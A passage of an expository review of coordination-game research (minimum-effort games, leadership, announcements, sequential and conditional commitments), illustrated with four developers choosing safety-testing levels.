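In the earlier experiments, groups that started large never coordinated efficiently, although large firms often seem to. Weber suggests in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) that successful large groups may have begun as small ones. He started with small groups, which find coordination easier, and slowly added players. Some of the resulting large groups coordinated efficiently, but high effort eventually collapsed in many of the grown groups.

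According to Devetag and Ortmann, for high effort to survive as a group grows, the group must build trust slowly and newcomers must know its history. The break-even rule suggests why both matter. Suppose effort costs half its benefit. In a new group of eleven, each player needs 93% confidence in each of the other ten. If ten players already rely on one another and an eleventh joins, each of the ten needs only 50% confidence in the newcomer. The newcomer needs 50% confidence that all ten will keep choosing high effort, which a record of earlier rounds may provide.

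A newcomer who has not seen that record is in the same position as someone playing with ten strangers. The existing members also have to believe that the newcomer has seen it, or they have reason to lower their own effort. Adding several people at once makes this harder.

Newcomers in Weber's experiment did not choose which group to join, but in the experiment reported in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave a group and groups could merge. Large groups with efficient outcomes came to prevail in most of the experimental communities. They grew from small groups that seemed to set a norm of maximum effort and did not overreact to an occasional dip in effort, and players who had doubted the norm at first came to accept it. However, larger groups offered higher returns in this version of the game, which gave players a reason to merge that the ordinary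 minimum-effort game lacks. Groups that form freely can still fail in the same way as fixed ones when one person's low effort can do great damage to the outcome.

### How common is coordination failure?

Colin Camerer's 2003 review of experiments on strategic behaviour lists "Coordination failure is common" among its basic conclusions. Devetag and Ortmann quote this at the start of their survey, but conclude that failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

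Much of the disagreement comes from counting different experiments. Devetag and Ortmann do not dispute that large groups collapse in the plain minimum-effort game, and their own list of replications is good evidence for it. They base their case on the many changes that improve the outcome, including smaller groups, lower effort costs, more rounds at lower stakes, communication and a fee for the right to play. Several of these are coordination devices, and others make the game easier. They show that people can avoid failure, but they are little evidence of how a large group would do in the original game without help.

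The survey's best evidence against Camerer comes from an experiment without such help. Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight people play 75 stag hunts in changing pairs. The risky option paid 1 if both players chose it and nothing if only one did, while the safe option paid an amount between 0 and 1 that changed from round to round. That amount is also the break-even probability, meaning how likely the other player must be to choose the risky option for both options to pay the same on average. The experimenters kept scrambling the options' labels so that players could not repeat a familiar choice. When the safe payoff was above 1/2, which makes the safe equilibrium risk dominant, players still took the risky option 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten. They seem to have learned to look for the best equilibrium whatever the safe option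 paid.

An earlier experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross also used pairs and changing partners, but kept the safe payoff at 0.8 of the best one throughout. The result was very different, with widespread failure to reach the best payoff when players could not communicate. Experience with many versions of the game may therefore help more than repeating a single version. Because both experiments used pairs, neither shows that experience would help a group of 15 in the same way.

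The share of experiments that end in coordination failure is not a reliable estimate of how often failure happens, because researchers choose the payoffs and group sizes, often to produce the result they want to study. Devetag and Ortmann say a proper meta-analysis was not yet possible when they wrote, mainly because few experimenters had changed one thing at a time.

Their claim about groups outside the laboratory is harder to assess. They argue that real groups can usually talk, watch one another and gain experience in similar situations, all of which helped in experiments. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers had given little attention to whether the results carry over to real organisations. Real groups may also face obstacles that experimenters remove, such as disagreement about how much effort the task needs.

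### Which features predict failure

The evidence is strongest for the effect of group size. Large groups have repeatedly failed to coordinate on high effort in different laboratories, while pairs with the same payoffs have often succeeded. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Knez and Camerer in which coordination became steadily worse as groups grew, with the largest drop in efficiency between two players and three. Knez and Camerer suggested that a third player changes the nature of the problem, because each player then has to consider what the other two believe about each other. Goeree and Holt point out that effort in those experiments cost half its benefit. At that cost, the potential favours neither effort level in a pair but favours low effort in a group of three. Goeree and Holt's own group of three reached maximum effort when the cost of effort was low, so the number three is probably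 not special in itself.

How efforts combine may matter even more than group size. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin compared groups of five and seven in games where the reward depended on either the second-lowest or the fourth-lowest effort. In the first round, players responded more strongly to which effort set the reward than to group size. A group is much safer if it can tolerate one or two low efforts than if it can tolerate none.

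There is also good evidence that costly effort, meaning a low b/c, leads to coordination failure. Two studies, one by Goeree and Holt and one by Myung and Romero, varied only the cost of effort, and both found lower effort at higher cost, in groups of two, three and four. Devetag and Ortmann report that raising the payoff of the best equilibrium also helps groups coordinate. The exact cost at which a group will fail is uncertain, since groups that face the same cost can settle on very different effort levels.

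The evidence that coarse feedback discourages effort is weaker. A player who learns only the group's minimum cannot tell whether one person or everyone chose it, but when van Huyck and colleagues announced every player's effort in some of their large groups, it made little difference. Devetag and Ortmann find that information about the spread of choices seems to help on balance, especially in small groups, but they cite results on both sides. Letting players watch one another as they choose is a much bigger change than giving them any of this information after the round.

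A bad history is the hardest of these features to judge. Its effect is clearest when the reward depends on the median. In van Huyck and colleagues' median experiments, groups of nine stayed at their first median, even when every member would have preferred a higher level. Devetag and Ortmann warn that those games also had steep penalties, and sometimes outright losses, for straying from the median, which may have kept players in place. Goeree and Holt used milder penalties in a three-player median game, and average effort varied with the cost of effort.

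History hardly seems to matter in large minimum-effort groups, because they end at the lowest effort level whether or not they have recently done well. Fixed pairs recovered even after their members had done badly with other people. History may matter more in groups of intermediate size, where payoffs alone do not determine the outcome and a few bad rounds could. But a low start may cause a group's later failure or merely show that its members were pessimistic to begin with, and we cannot tell which from the sessions that Goeree and Holt describe.

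## Announcements and first movers

A player who speaks or acts first can change the others' effort only by changing what they expect of that player and of each other. An announcement is an easy way to try this. Publicly committing to high effort is riskier, because the player must make that effort whether or not the others follow.

### What an announcement proves

Suppose one of the four developers announces that it will test at 40. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that such an announcement proves nothing, because the speaker wants the others to choose high effort whatever it intends to do itself. A developer that secretly plans to test at 20 earns 100 if another developer stays at 0, and 220 if all the others test at 20 or more. It gains if its announcement raises their testing, and if they discount what they hear, announcing 40 may raise their testing more than truthfully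 announcing 20. A developer that plans to test at 0 earns 200 whatever the others do, so a false announcement doesn't change its payoff. In Aumann's two-player example the motive to mislead is stronger, since even a player who takes the safe option earns more when the other takes the risk.

Joseph Farrell had proposed a weaker test in 1988, under which an announcement is credible if the speaker would want to carry it out once the others believed it. A developer that expects the other three to believe it and test at 40 does best by keeping its word, so its announcement passes. Economists call such an announcement self-committing. They call an announcement self-signalling if the speaker would want to make it only when it was true, and the developer's announcement does not meet that condition.

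The two tests suit developers in different positions. If a developer has already decided how much safety testing to do, the others learn nothing about that decision from its announcement, as Aumann said. If it will decide only after seeing whether the others are convinced, being believed gives it a reason to do what it announced. A company that publishes a plan months before testing starts may well be in the second position.

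When there are more than two players, a player who fully believes the speaker also has to believe that all the other listeners will act on the message, as *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2014) points out. A developer that trusts the announcement of 40 has one fewer competitor to worry about, but the two that said nothing can still bring the minimum down to 0.

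### Who speaks and who hears

One way around this difficulty is to let every player send a message. In Blume and Ortmann's (2007) minimum-effort game, each player announced their intended effort before choosing, and after each round players learned only the group's minimum. Dong and colleagues report that the messages significantly increased efficiency compared with groups that could not communicate. The messages were still cheap talk, but each player heard from every other player whose low effort could reduce their payoff.

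Announcements by a single speaker have worked less well. In an experiment by Weber, Camerer, Rottenstreich and Knez, a randomly chosen leader read out a prepared statement after the second round, urging everyone to coordinate. The speech worked in pairs but not in groups of ten. In a pair, the listener has to trust only the speaker, but in a larger group each listener must also expect the other listeners to follow the advice.

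It also matters whether players know what the others have heard. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) let people who had finished the game leave advice for the next players, and varied whether the advice was private, common knowledge or "almost" common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, cite this experiment as evidence that communication works less well when the message is not common knowledge.

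If a respected adviser privately urges one developer to test at 40, that developer does not learn whether the others received the same advice. Even if it guesses that they did, the others may not know that it was advised too, and so may doubt that it will test at that level. Advising all four developers in the same room removes the doubt about who heard the advice and who knows that the others heard it, but each developer must still judge whether the others will follow it.

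Dong and colleagues note that the benefits of communication have also been found to depend on how clear messages are and what they cost to send. Cartwright and colleagues cite an experiment by Manzini, Sadrieh and Vriend in which costly messages failed because players avoided paying for them.

### Moving first

A developer could instead do its testing first, where the others can see it. Aumann's objection then no longer applies, because the effort has already been made. With two developers, this is enough to get both to test at 40. Once the first has tested at 40, the second does best to match it, and the first can foresee this, so it tests at 40. The first developer only has to trust that the second understands the payoffs, and doesn't have to rely on its goodwill.

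With four developers, the three that have not yet chosen still face a minimum-effort game among themselves. The leader gains 40 if all three follow and loses 200 if even one stays at 0.

Cartwright and colleagues analyse how having a leader choose first changes each player's incentives. A follower is uncertain about n − 2 others, one fewer than when everybody chooses at once. The leader is still uncertain about n − 1, and so has more reason for caution than a follower, but its choice may influence all of them. A high choice by the leader can be a focal point, a choice that stands out as the natural one for everybody, and some followers may feel obliged to match it. Whether leaders choose high effort depends on whether they expect this influence to outweigh the extra risk.

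Some followers may choose 0 whatever the leader does. Suppose the rest match the leader, and each follower's type is independent of the others'. The table gives the expected payoff from testing at 40 for the leader and for a follower who matches. Testing at 0 earns 200.

| Share of followers who always choose 0 | Chance that all three match | Leader's expected payoff | Matching follower's expected payoff |
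|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 206 | 217 |
| 10% | 73% | 175 | 194 |
| 20% | 51% | 123 | 154 |
| 30% | 34% | 82 | 118 |

Leading with 40 is worthwhile only if fewer than about 6% of followers are unresponsive. For a follower who matches the leader, the limit is about 9%. A leader can tolerate far more unresponsive followers when the benefit is larger relative to the cost. If the benefit were twice the cost, as in van Huyck and colleagues' game, leading with the highest effort would be worthwhile with up to about 21% unresponsive followers.

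Like a visible commitment, an announcement gives followers a focal point, but it leaves them uncertain about what the speaker will do. Dong and colleagues therefore expected followers to respond more strongly to a leader's example than to a suggestion. But a suggestion carries no risk for the leader, so leaders would probably suggest more effort than they would be willing to make first. These two effects oppose each other, and theory does not determine which kind of leader will produce the higher minimum.

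### Leaders in milder games

Cartwright and colleagues tested leading by example with 108 participants at the University of Kent. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds and chose efforts from 1 to 7, with the payoffs van Huyck and colleagues had used. In some groups the computer picked a new leader at random each round. In others, whoever chose first became the leader. Other groups of three and four chose simultaneously. After each round the players learned only the lowest effort.

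In the first round, efforts were no different with a leader than without one. By the tenth round, efforts with a leader were higher than in four-player groups without one, but not higher than in three-player groups. Overall, having one of the four players lead was no better than having one player fewer. Average payoffs per round were 0.69 in groups of four without a leader, 0.74 with a random leader, 0.80 with a volunteer and 0.87 in groups of three.

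Followers responded more strongly than this average suggests when the leader chose a high number. When the leader chose 7 in the first round, followers chose 5.2 on average, compared with 4.3 in the groups of three, so they were doing more than adjusting for one player whose choice was certain. The first round is the best test of this effect because in later rounds leaders may choose 7 in groups that are already doing well.

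Leaders also helped some groups to recover. Of the 37 groups that had a leader and a minimum of 1 at some point, 12 later reached a minimum of 5 or more, each time after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. No group without a leader recovered to that level. But 10 of the 37 had a minimum of 1 in every round, including some groups in which a leader chose 7 several times.

Cartwright and colleagues blame the limited success mainly on leaders, who chose 7 in only about a third of rounds and 1 in about a quarter. Leaders had some reason to be cautious, since a player could always get 0.70 by choosing 1. Random leaders who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average, while their followers earned 0.81. Volunteers who chose 7 earned 0.82, and their followers 0.95. Leaders who chose 7 helped the group, but they gained less than their followers and sometimes lost by it.

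The same problem may explain why volunteers did not lead significantly better than players picked at random. Someone who trusts the followers but expects any other leader to choose 1 should volunteer. In Cartwright and colleagues' illustration, a player who is 90% sure of both expects at least 1.18 from leading with 7 and at most 0.76 from waiting. But a player who expects someone else to set a good example would rather follow. If enough players think this way, the one who leads may never have meant to choose high effort.

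Sahin, Eckel and Komai (2015) compared leading by example with leading by suggestion in groups of six that played for 20 rounds, with contributions from 0 to 9. The leader was the member with the best score on ten trivia questions, and everyone knew the leader was chosen this way. The average contribution was 4.49 without a leader, 7.15 when the leader contributed first and 7.53 when the leader only made suggestions. Both kinds of leader clearly helped, but the difference between them was too small to be meaningful. In the first round, leaders suggested 8.0 on average but contributed only 6.6 when they had to go first, which fits the expectation that people are bolder with suggestions than with their own money.

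They also ran a version in which the reward depended on average contributions. Leaders made no significant difference there, and followers contributed less than leaders who had set an example, as we would expect if followers were tempted to free-ride. However, contributions in that game were already high without a leader, at 6.14, which left less room for improvement.

The most hopeful result for larger groups comes from a study by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch that was unfinished when Cartwright and colleagues described it. In each ten-player group, the member with the highest test score led by example in every round. Effort was high from the start and stayed high if players saw the group's minimum after each round, but declined if they did not. A permanent leader chosen for ability may be easier to follow than a different random player each round. Players who saw the minimum could also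 tell that the others were following.

### Leaders in the four-developer game

Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of leader under harder conditions. They divided 252 students at the University of Nottingham into 63 groups of four, which stayed together for 20 rounds. The payoffs were the same as in the four-developer example. Thirty groups played ten rounds without a leader and then ten with one, 28 did the reverse, and five control groups never had a leader. In half of the groups with leaders, the leader suggested an effort level and then chose at the same time as everyone else. In the other half, the leader chose first and the followers saw the choice. The computer picked each leader at random, and the same person led for all ten rounds.

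Of the 35 groups that started without a leader, 32 had a minimum of 0 in the tenth round. Twenty-seven of these then received a leader. Forty-eight of their 108 members raised their effort in round 11, and average effort rose to 14. Some of this increase came from the pause and fresh start, since effort also rose slightly in the control groups, but it rose more in the groups with a leader. Their minimums hardly moved, however, so the players who had raised their effort earned less than those who had not. By round 20 all 27 groups had a minimum of 0 again.

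Groups that had a leader from the start did better, though most of them still failed.

| First ten rounds | Groups with a minimum above 0 in round 10 | In round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a leader | 3 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| With a leader, who was then removed | 9 of 28 | 5 of 28 |

Suggestions and examples were about equally effective: suggestions succeeded in 4 of 14 groups and examples in 5 of 14. Three of the nine successful groups fell to 0 as soon as they lost their leader. The other six had already shared several rounds of success, but not all of them kept going.

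Leaders raised effort, but much of the extra effort was wasted, and the groups' earnings did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Over all 20 rounds, players in groups that had a leader at some point earned an average of 191 per round, compared with 183 in the control groups. Both figures are below the 200 per round that any player could have earned by always choosing 0.

To find out why, Dong and colleagues asked each follower to enter a choice for every level the leader might suggest or choose. The two most common patterns were to match or exceed the leader at every level and to enter 0 for every level. At first there were more matchers, but followers who always chose 0 became more common in every version of the experiment.

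In the failed groups that received a suggestion, about 30% of followers would have chosen 0 in response to a suggested 40 in round 11, rising to about 75% by round 20. Even 30% is about five times the 6% that a leader can tolerate. Dong and colleagues used followers' actual responses to calculate a leader's expected earnings from each effort level in the first round with a leader. The best choice was 0 for both kinds of leader, with or without a history of failure. A follower who matched the leader also had a lower expected payoff than one who chose 0.

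One unresponsive follower is therefore enough to make a leader's commitment fail, and any followers who match the leader lose as much as the leader does. The follower who stays at 0 has no reason to change unless they expect the other followers to match the leader again.

Leaders were partly to blame, because those who suggested an effort above 0 then chose less than they had suggested about 44% of the time. In the groups that began with a suggestion, leaders suggested 30 on average in the first round and chose 21, while their followers chose 25. Followers who believed a leader who then chose less paid for effort that was wasted. Over all ten rounds, followers responded more strongly to examples than to suggestions. Examples did not produce better results overall, because leaders who had to go first chose lower efforts than other leaders suggested.

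This result differs from Cartwright and colleagues' finding that leaders were more at fault than followers. Different payoffs may explain much of the discrepancy. When the benefit is twice the cost, a group can recover from a round or two in which someone fails to follow, and a persistent leader has time to win people over. When the benefit is only 1.2 times the cost, persistence is expensive, and a follower who has lost 200 once has good reason not to try again.

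### Why timing matters

In the first round, the early leaders chose 21 on average, about the same as the 20 that players chose without a leader. But the average group minimum was 10.7 with a leader and 5.1 without one. The leader's number gave the followers a common cue, so their choices were closer together and less effort was wasted. As with the regulator's request in the earlier example, a shared cue can raise the minimum without raising average effort.

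Players in a new group have different guesses about what the others will do, and a leader can bring these guesses together. After ten rounds of failure, the guesses no longer differ much, because everyone has seen effort lose money and the others will most likely choose 0. A leader must then persuade everyone to abandon this shared expectation in the same round, even though their experience supports it.

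The experiment suggests that this happens partly because choices of 0 spread from player to player. When leaders chose first, followers who had just been through ten failed rounds were initially about as willing to match them as followers in new groups, and the gap opened later. The more zeros a follower had seen among the other players in a round, the more likely that follower was to choose 0 at every level in the next. A few more zeros at the start therefore led to many more by the end. In the groups with suggestions, by contrast, a history of failure made followers less responsive from the first round.

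### Groups that are already stuck

In Brandts and Cooper's turnaround game, a group plays with a bonus of 6 until effort collapses, and then the experimenters change the conditions. In the first experiments, they raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. All three increases raised effort, and the size of the increase made little difference, which supports Brandts and Cooper's view that a higher bonus works as a coordination device.

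In later experiments, a participant acted as the firm's manager and could set the bonus and send messages to the employees. Messages seemed to matter more than money. Even so, 9 of 27 groups failed completely over the last five rounds. Because the managers controlled both the bonus and the messages, those who sent persuasive messages may also have set the bonus more sensibly, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

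Brandts and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 295 students at Florida State University, in 59 groups of five. After six rounds with a bonus of 6, the minimum effort was 0 in 55 of the groups. For the next twelve rounds, the bonus stayed at 6 for some groups and rose to 10 for others. Some groups had no leader, some had a leader picked at random, and some elected one. A leader could type any message to the group before each round, but chose effort at the same time as everyone else. After each round, players saw only the group's minimum. The table gives the average minimum effort in the last six rounds.

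| | No leader | Random leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus stays at 6 | 0 | 19.8 | 25.5 |
| Bonus rises to 10 | 5.2 | 30.3 | 38.7 |

Without a leader, raising the bonus by two-thirds had little effect. It made a turnaround less risky, because the benefit was now twice the cost, but players still had no signal for when to attempt one. A leader who could only talk raised the minimum effort by about 20 even at the old bonus. With an elected leader and the higher bonus, every group spent a long stretch at the highest effort.

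These results count strongly against predicting effort from payoffs alone. The potential favours the lowest effort in a group of five at both bonuses, yet the leaders' messages affected effort more than the money did.

Elected leaders did somewhat better than randomly chosen ones, although the evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that leaders help. Voters preferred candidates who had scored well on a trivia quiz and had worked hard in the first six rounds, but neither quality explained the leaders' success. Elected leaders sent more of the kinds of message associated with higher effort, but they did not work harder, relative to their followers, than randomly chosen leaders did. Brandts and colleagues suggest that winning an election made leaders feel more responsible for the group. Because the leaders wrote their own messages, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect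 of the messages from the effect of the people who wrote them.

Random leaders at a bonus of 6 did surprisingly well here, given that the Nottingham leaders rescued no groups. The payoffs were the same, and recovery should have been harder for the Florida groups, which were larger and saw less of what their members did. The most obvious difference is that leaders in Nottingham could send only a number, while leaders in Florida could write sentences. A leader who can write sentences can explain why everyone gains at 40, ask them all to switch in this round rather than gradually, and urge them to try again if the first attempt fails. Dong and colleagues also think the bare suggestions in their experiment were too simple for such a harsh game.

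Other differences may have contributed. The Nottingham groups had failed for ten rounds before they got a leader, compared with six in Florida, and the students came from different universities. The unusual way followers entered their choices is a less likely cause, because Dong and colleagues ran two sessions in which followers simply responded to the leader's choice and found no significant difference.

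## Stepwise and conditional commitments

When a leader moves first in a group of four, each of the three followers still has to guess what the other two will do. They have much less to guess if they also commit one at a time, where everyone can see. Players can also make each commitment conditional on the others.

### One after another

Suppose the four developers choose their testing efforts in a fixed order, and each choice is public and final. The last developer sees the other three efforts and, as always in this game, does best to match the lowest. The third developer knows that the fourth won't pull the minimum below the lowest of the first three efforts, so it also does best to match the lowest effort it has seen. The same goes for the second. The first developer can therefore count on the others to match whatever it does. If it chooses x, it earns 200 + x, so it chooses 40, and the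 other three follow.

Reasoning from the end like this is called backward induction. It leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's plan is best from every point of the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Everyone at 40 is the only such outcome here, because each developer has a single best choice in every situation. If plans didn't have to be best at unreached points, all four developers planning to choose 0 whatever they saw would also be an equilibrium, because none could gain by changing only its own plan. But the fourth developer's plan isn't believable, because it would lose 40 by choosing 0 after seeing three choices of 40.

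This argument holds for any number of developers and any size of bonus, as long as b exceeds c. Under simultaneous choice, by contrast, a larger group or a smaller bonus makes high effort much harder to justify. The first developer does need confidence in the others' reasoning. It must believe that the second developer understands the payoffs, that the second believes the same of the third, and so on.

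### A later developer who may not match

Suppose the first three developers are completely reliable but think the fourth will choose 0 with probability r, whatever it sees. The third developer then expects 240(1 − r) from testing at 40 after the first two have done so. If r is above 1/6, it does better by choosing 0, which means doing no testing. The second developer foresees this and also chooses 0, and so does the first.

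If the same doubt applies independently to every later developer, the first developer is in the same position as a leader with three followers and can accept a failure rate of about 6%. The second can accept 9% and the third 17%. At a rate of 10%, the third developer would choose 40 if the first two had, but this never happens because the second would not match the first's choice of 40.

Moving in sequence still limits the damage when a developer fails. With one leader and three simultaneous followers, if one follower chooses 0, the leader and the two followers that matched the leader each lose 200. In the full sequence, if the second developer chooses 0, the third and fourth see this and also choose 0, so only the first loses money.

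The order matters for the same reason. Suppose only one developer's choice is uncertain, with a 20% chance that it chooses 0. If it goes last, nobody tests and everyone earns 200. If it goes first, the others can match its choice, so they risk nothing and expect to earn 232 each. However, a developer may be more willing to choose 40 after three others have done so than when it has to go first, so putting the doubtful developer first could make it less reliable.

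In Dong and colleagues' experiment, far more than 6% of followers ignored the leader. But the followers chose at the same time, so one who stayed at 0 may have doubted that the others would follow. The last developer in a full sequence has no such reason for caution, so the experiment probably overstates how often a last mover would fail to match. It is less informative about the developers in the middle, who still depend on someone after them.

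### Posted efforts and random revisions

It is hard to get independent companies to make irrevocable choices in a fixed order. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) analyses a looser arrangement. Each player starts with a prepared action and gets chances to revise it at random times until a fixed deadline. The players observe one another throughout, and only each player's last action counts.

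For half an hour before trading opens on Nasdaq or Euronext, traders can submit, change and withdraw orders, while the exchange publishes the orders and the price they imply. Only the orders still in place at the opening are binding. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) uses this example and stresses that it differs from cheap talk. A trader who posts an order may not get another chance to change it, so every order posted has some probability of becoming final.

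They proved a result for two-player common-interest games, in which both players strictly prefer the same outcome to all others. If the posting period is long enough, the players reach that outcome with probability arbitrarily close to 1 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The minimum-effort game is a common-interest game, so the result covers any pair of developers.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose that both developers have posted 40. A developer that lowers its post might get no further chance to raise it, and would then finish with 230 or less instead of 240, so very close to the deadline it prefers to stay at 40. Because each developer knows that the other will stay at 40 then, the same holds slightly earlier, and so on back to the start. Neither developer therefore leaves 40 once both have posted it.

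Second, suppose that only one developer has posted 40. The other will raise its own post at its next chance, because that takes them both to the outcome that neither leaves. A developer can therefore post 40 early and wait. If the other gets three more chances on average, it has a 95% probability of getting at least one, so the first developer expects at least 228, compared with 200 from staying at 0. A longer period can make the risk that the other gets no chance arbitrarily small. The result therefore holds even when the low equilibrium is risk dominant, as it is for two developers with a bonus of 6.

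Calcagno and colleagues list three conditions that the argument needs. The players must see each other's posts, since otherwise a post cannot influence anybody. They must revise at different times, because if they always revised together, they could repeat the bad equilibrium at every opportunity, and neither could gain by departing from it alone. The number of actions must be finite, so that each player has a clear reason to match near the deadline. An experiment on financial markets by Biais and colleagues, which Calcagno and colleagues describe, illustrates the second condition. Its players communicated in a single round, all choosing simultaneously, and both good and bad outcomes occurred whether or not the communication was binding.

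### More than two developers

In a larger group, the first step of the proof still holds, but the second fails. If one developer posts 40 while three others are at 0, more than one player still has to move.

Calcagno and colleagues therefore add a condition on how similar the players' interests are. For each outcome, take the amount by which a player falls short of its best payoff, as a share of the most it could fall short. The number K is the largest ratio between two players' shares. If one developer tests at 40 and another at 0, the first falls short by 240 out of a possible 240, and the second by 40 out of 240, so K is 6. In general K equals b/(b − c) in the minimum-effort game. When n players receive chances to revise equally often, their condition is K < (n − 1)/(n − 2), which simplifies to

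c/b < 1/(n − 1).

A pair always satisfies this. Four developers would satisfy it only with a bonus above 15, and theirs is 6.

The condition guarantees the good outcome, but a game that doesn't meet it can still reach that outcome. Calcagno and colleagues use a three-player example to show that something like the condition is necessary. In their example, a bad outcome can last no matter how long the posting period is. A player who sticks with the good action can end up with the worst payoff after someone else switches, and cannot escape by switching too. A developer stranded at 40, by contrast, can go back to 0 and earn 200 as long as it gets another chance.

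That difference is enough. Suppose the four developers can post only 0 or 40, and all get chances to revise equally often. Time is measured in average waits, where one average wait is the average time between one developer's chances. Working back from the deadline gives the following rule for a developer with a chance to revise.

| Other developers currently at 40 | Post 40 if the time left is more than |
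|---|---|
| Three | 0 |
| Two | 2.6 average waits |
| One | 3.1 average waits |
| None | 3.4 average waits |

When more than 3.4 average waits remain, every developer posts 40 at its next chance, whatever the others have posted. If the period lasts ten average waits, all four finish at 40 with probability above 99%, even if they all start at 0.

Early posts are worth making because they carry almost no risk. If a developer posts 40 when the time left is 3.4 times the average wait between chances to revise, it has about a 3% chance of never being able to withdraw. Close to the deadline, withdrawal is much less certain, and a developer raises its post only if all the others have already raised theirs. Posts need to be safe enough at the start to attract developers but risky enough at the end to be taken seriously, and random revision meets both needs.

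All this assumes that the developers can carry out a long backward calculation and trust one another to do the same. Experiments can test whether people come close to this. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested a similar procedure in the minimum-effort game, with players communicating and gradually becoming committed to what they say. Theory again predicts only the efficient outcome. The procedure raised players' payoffs significantly and was more efficient than several forms of non-binding communication. The comparison with non-binding communication is valuable because talk alone sometimes helps in this game, so a comparison with silent groups would not have shown whether commitment added anything.

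### Commitments to match

A developer in a revision game has to wait for a chance to react to the others. It could instead promise in advance to test as much as whichever other developer tests least. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* builds a theory of such promises. Each player submits a reaction function, a rule that gives its action for every combination of the others' actions. An outcome is consistent with the submitted rules, or a fixed point, if each player's action is the one its own rule prescribes given the others' actions.

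The paper proposes doing this with smart contracts, which are programs that nobody can change once they are running on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Each player submits a rule and deposits enough money to cover its largest possible investment. A coordinating contract then finds a consistent outcome, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits. The contract can move deposited money by itself, but it could enforce testing effort only if someone could observe that effort.

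Computer scientists had already studied programs that play games on their owners' behalf. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two players who both wanted to cooperate could fail to do so because they had written their programs slightly differently. Rules that respond to actions avoid this problem, since it doesn't matter how the other player's rule is written.

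If all four developers commit to matching the lowest effort among the others, then everyone testing at 40 is consistent with those commitments. A developer that commits to match also takes no risk. If the lowest effort among the others is m, it tests at m and earns 200 + m, which is never below the 200 it could have had for certain. An unconditional commitment to 40 could leave it with nothing.

Two theorems in the paper single out matching as the rule to use in weakest-link games. The first shows that matching is the only rule with two properties. First, it does at least as well as conforming to any rule that all the others might share. For example, if every other developer tests at 30 when all the rest test at 30 or more, and at 0 otherwise, a developer that matches can also get everyone to 30. Second, it prescribes the same effort in any two situations that are the same for the player's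 own payoff. In a weakest-link game, the others affect a player's payoff only through their lowest effort, so a rule with the second property can respond only to that. A rule with the first property must match when all the others choose the same level, so a rule with both properties must always match the others' lowest effort. The theorem also shows that matching supports the highest effort in equilibrium against every rule that matches the others when they all choose the same effort and otherwise stays between their lowest and highest efforts.

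The second theorem covers what the paper calls high-risk games, where a player who chooses the highest effort while someone else is one step lower does worse than if everyone had chosen 0. The four developers are in such a game, since a developer that tests at 40 when the lowest of the others is at 30 earns 180, less than if all four had chosen 0. In a high-risk game, matching is the only rule that never does worse than any other, provided the others' rules never respond to more effort with less. Going above the others' lowest effort reduces a player's payoff too much to be worthwhile, and going below it holds everyone back. Raising its effort to the others' lowest gives the others no reason to lower their effort and may lead them to raise it.

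Results about this game are rarely sharpest when the cost of effort is high. But the theorem depends on how coarse the choices are. If the developers could choose any whole number up to 40, a developer testing at 40 when the lowest of the others was at 39 would earn 234, and the same bonus and cost would no longer count as high-risk. The theorem also doesn't cover Van Huyck and colleagues' game, because its benefit was twice the cost. Matching isn't bad advice in these games, but other rules may do equally well or sometimes better.

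### Which consistent outcome?

When all four developers commit to match the lowest effort among the others, everyone at 0 is also a consistent outcome, because each sees a lowest effort of 0 and does no testing. The same is true at 10, 20 and 30, so the consistent outcomes are exactly the five equilibria of the original game. The developers no longer have to choose an effort, but their commitments don't determine which of the five outcomes will happen.

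The paper resolves this by assuming that each player judges a set of rules by the consistent outcome it likes best. It calls this assumption optimism, but a lack of optimism is mainly what keeps players from the best outcome in the minimum-effort game. Commitments to match reduce the stakes, since a pessimistic developer now risks missing a gain of 40 where it previously risked a loss of 200, but they do not by themselves give it a reason to expect that gain.

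The contract could specify how to choose among the outcomes consistent with everyone's submitted rules. For example, it could start from a provisional effort of 40 for everyone, apply all the rules, and keep applying them to the result until nothing changes. If no rule lowers a player's effort when others raise theirs, this procedure always ends at the highest consistent outcome. Starting from 0 would end at the lowest.

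| Submitted commitments | Starting from 40 | Starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All four match | All test at 40 and earn 240 | All test at 0 and earn 200 |
| Three match, one always tests at 20 | All test at 20 and earn 220 | The three test at 0 and earn 200; the other earns 100 |
| Two match, two always test at 40 | All test at 40 and earn 240 | The two that match earn 200; the other two earn nothing |
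| One matches, three always test at 40 | All test at 40 and earn 240 | All test at 40 and earn 240 |

The right-hand column shows the same problem as before. Two developers that match can hold each other at 0 even when the other two have committed to 40. The starting point stops mattering only when a single matching developer is left.

Developers no longer need to be optimistic if they know that the contract starts from 40. For a developer that matches, the highest consistent outcome is also the one it likes best, so the second theorem holds with the contract's rule in place of the assumption of optimism. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* mentions a selection rule agreed in advance as an alternative but does not adopt it, on the grounds that other approaches could lead to still more equilibria. However, its computer simulations of a related game do use the highest consistent outcome.

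One bad equilibrium remains even then. If all the others have unconditionally committed to 0, a developer earns 200 whether it commits to matching them or to 0, so it neither gains nor loses by choosing to match. This is a much weaker obstacle than in the original game, where a developer that chooses high effort while the three others choose 0 loses everything.

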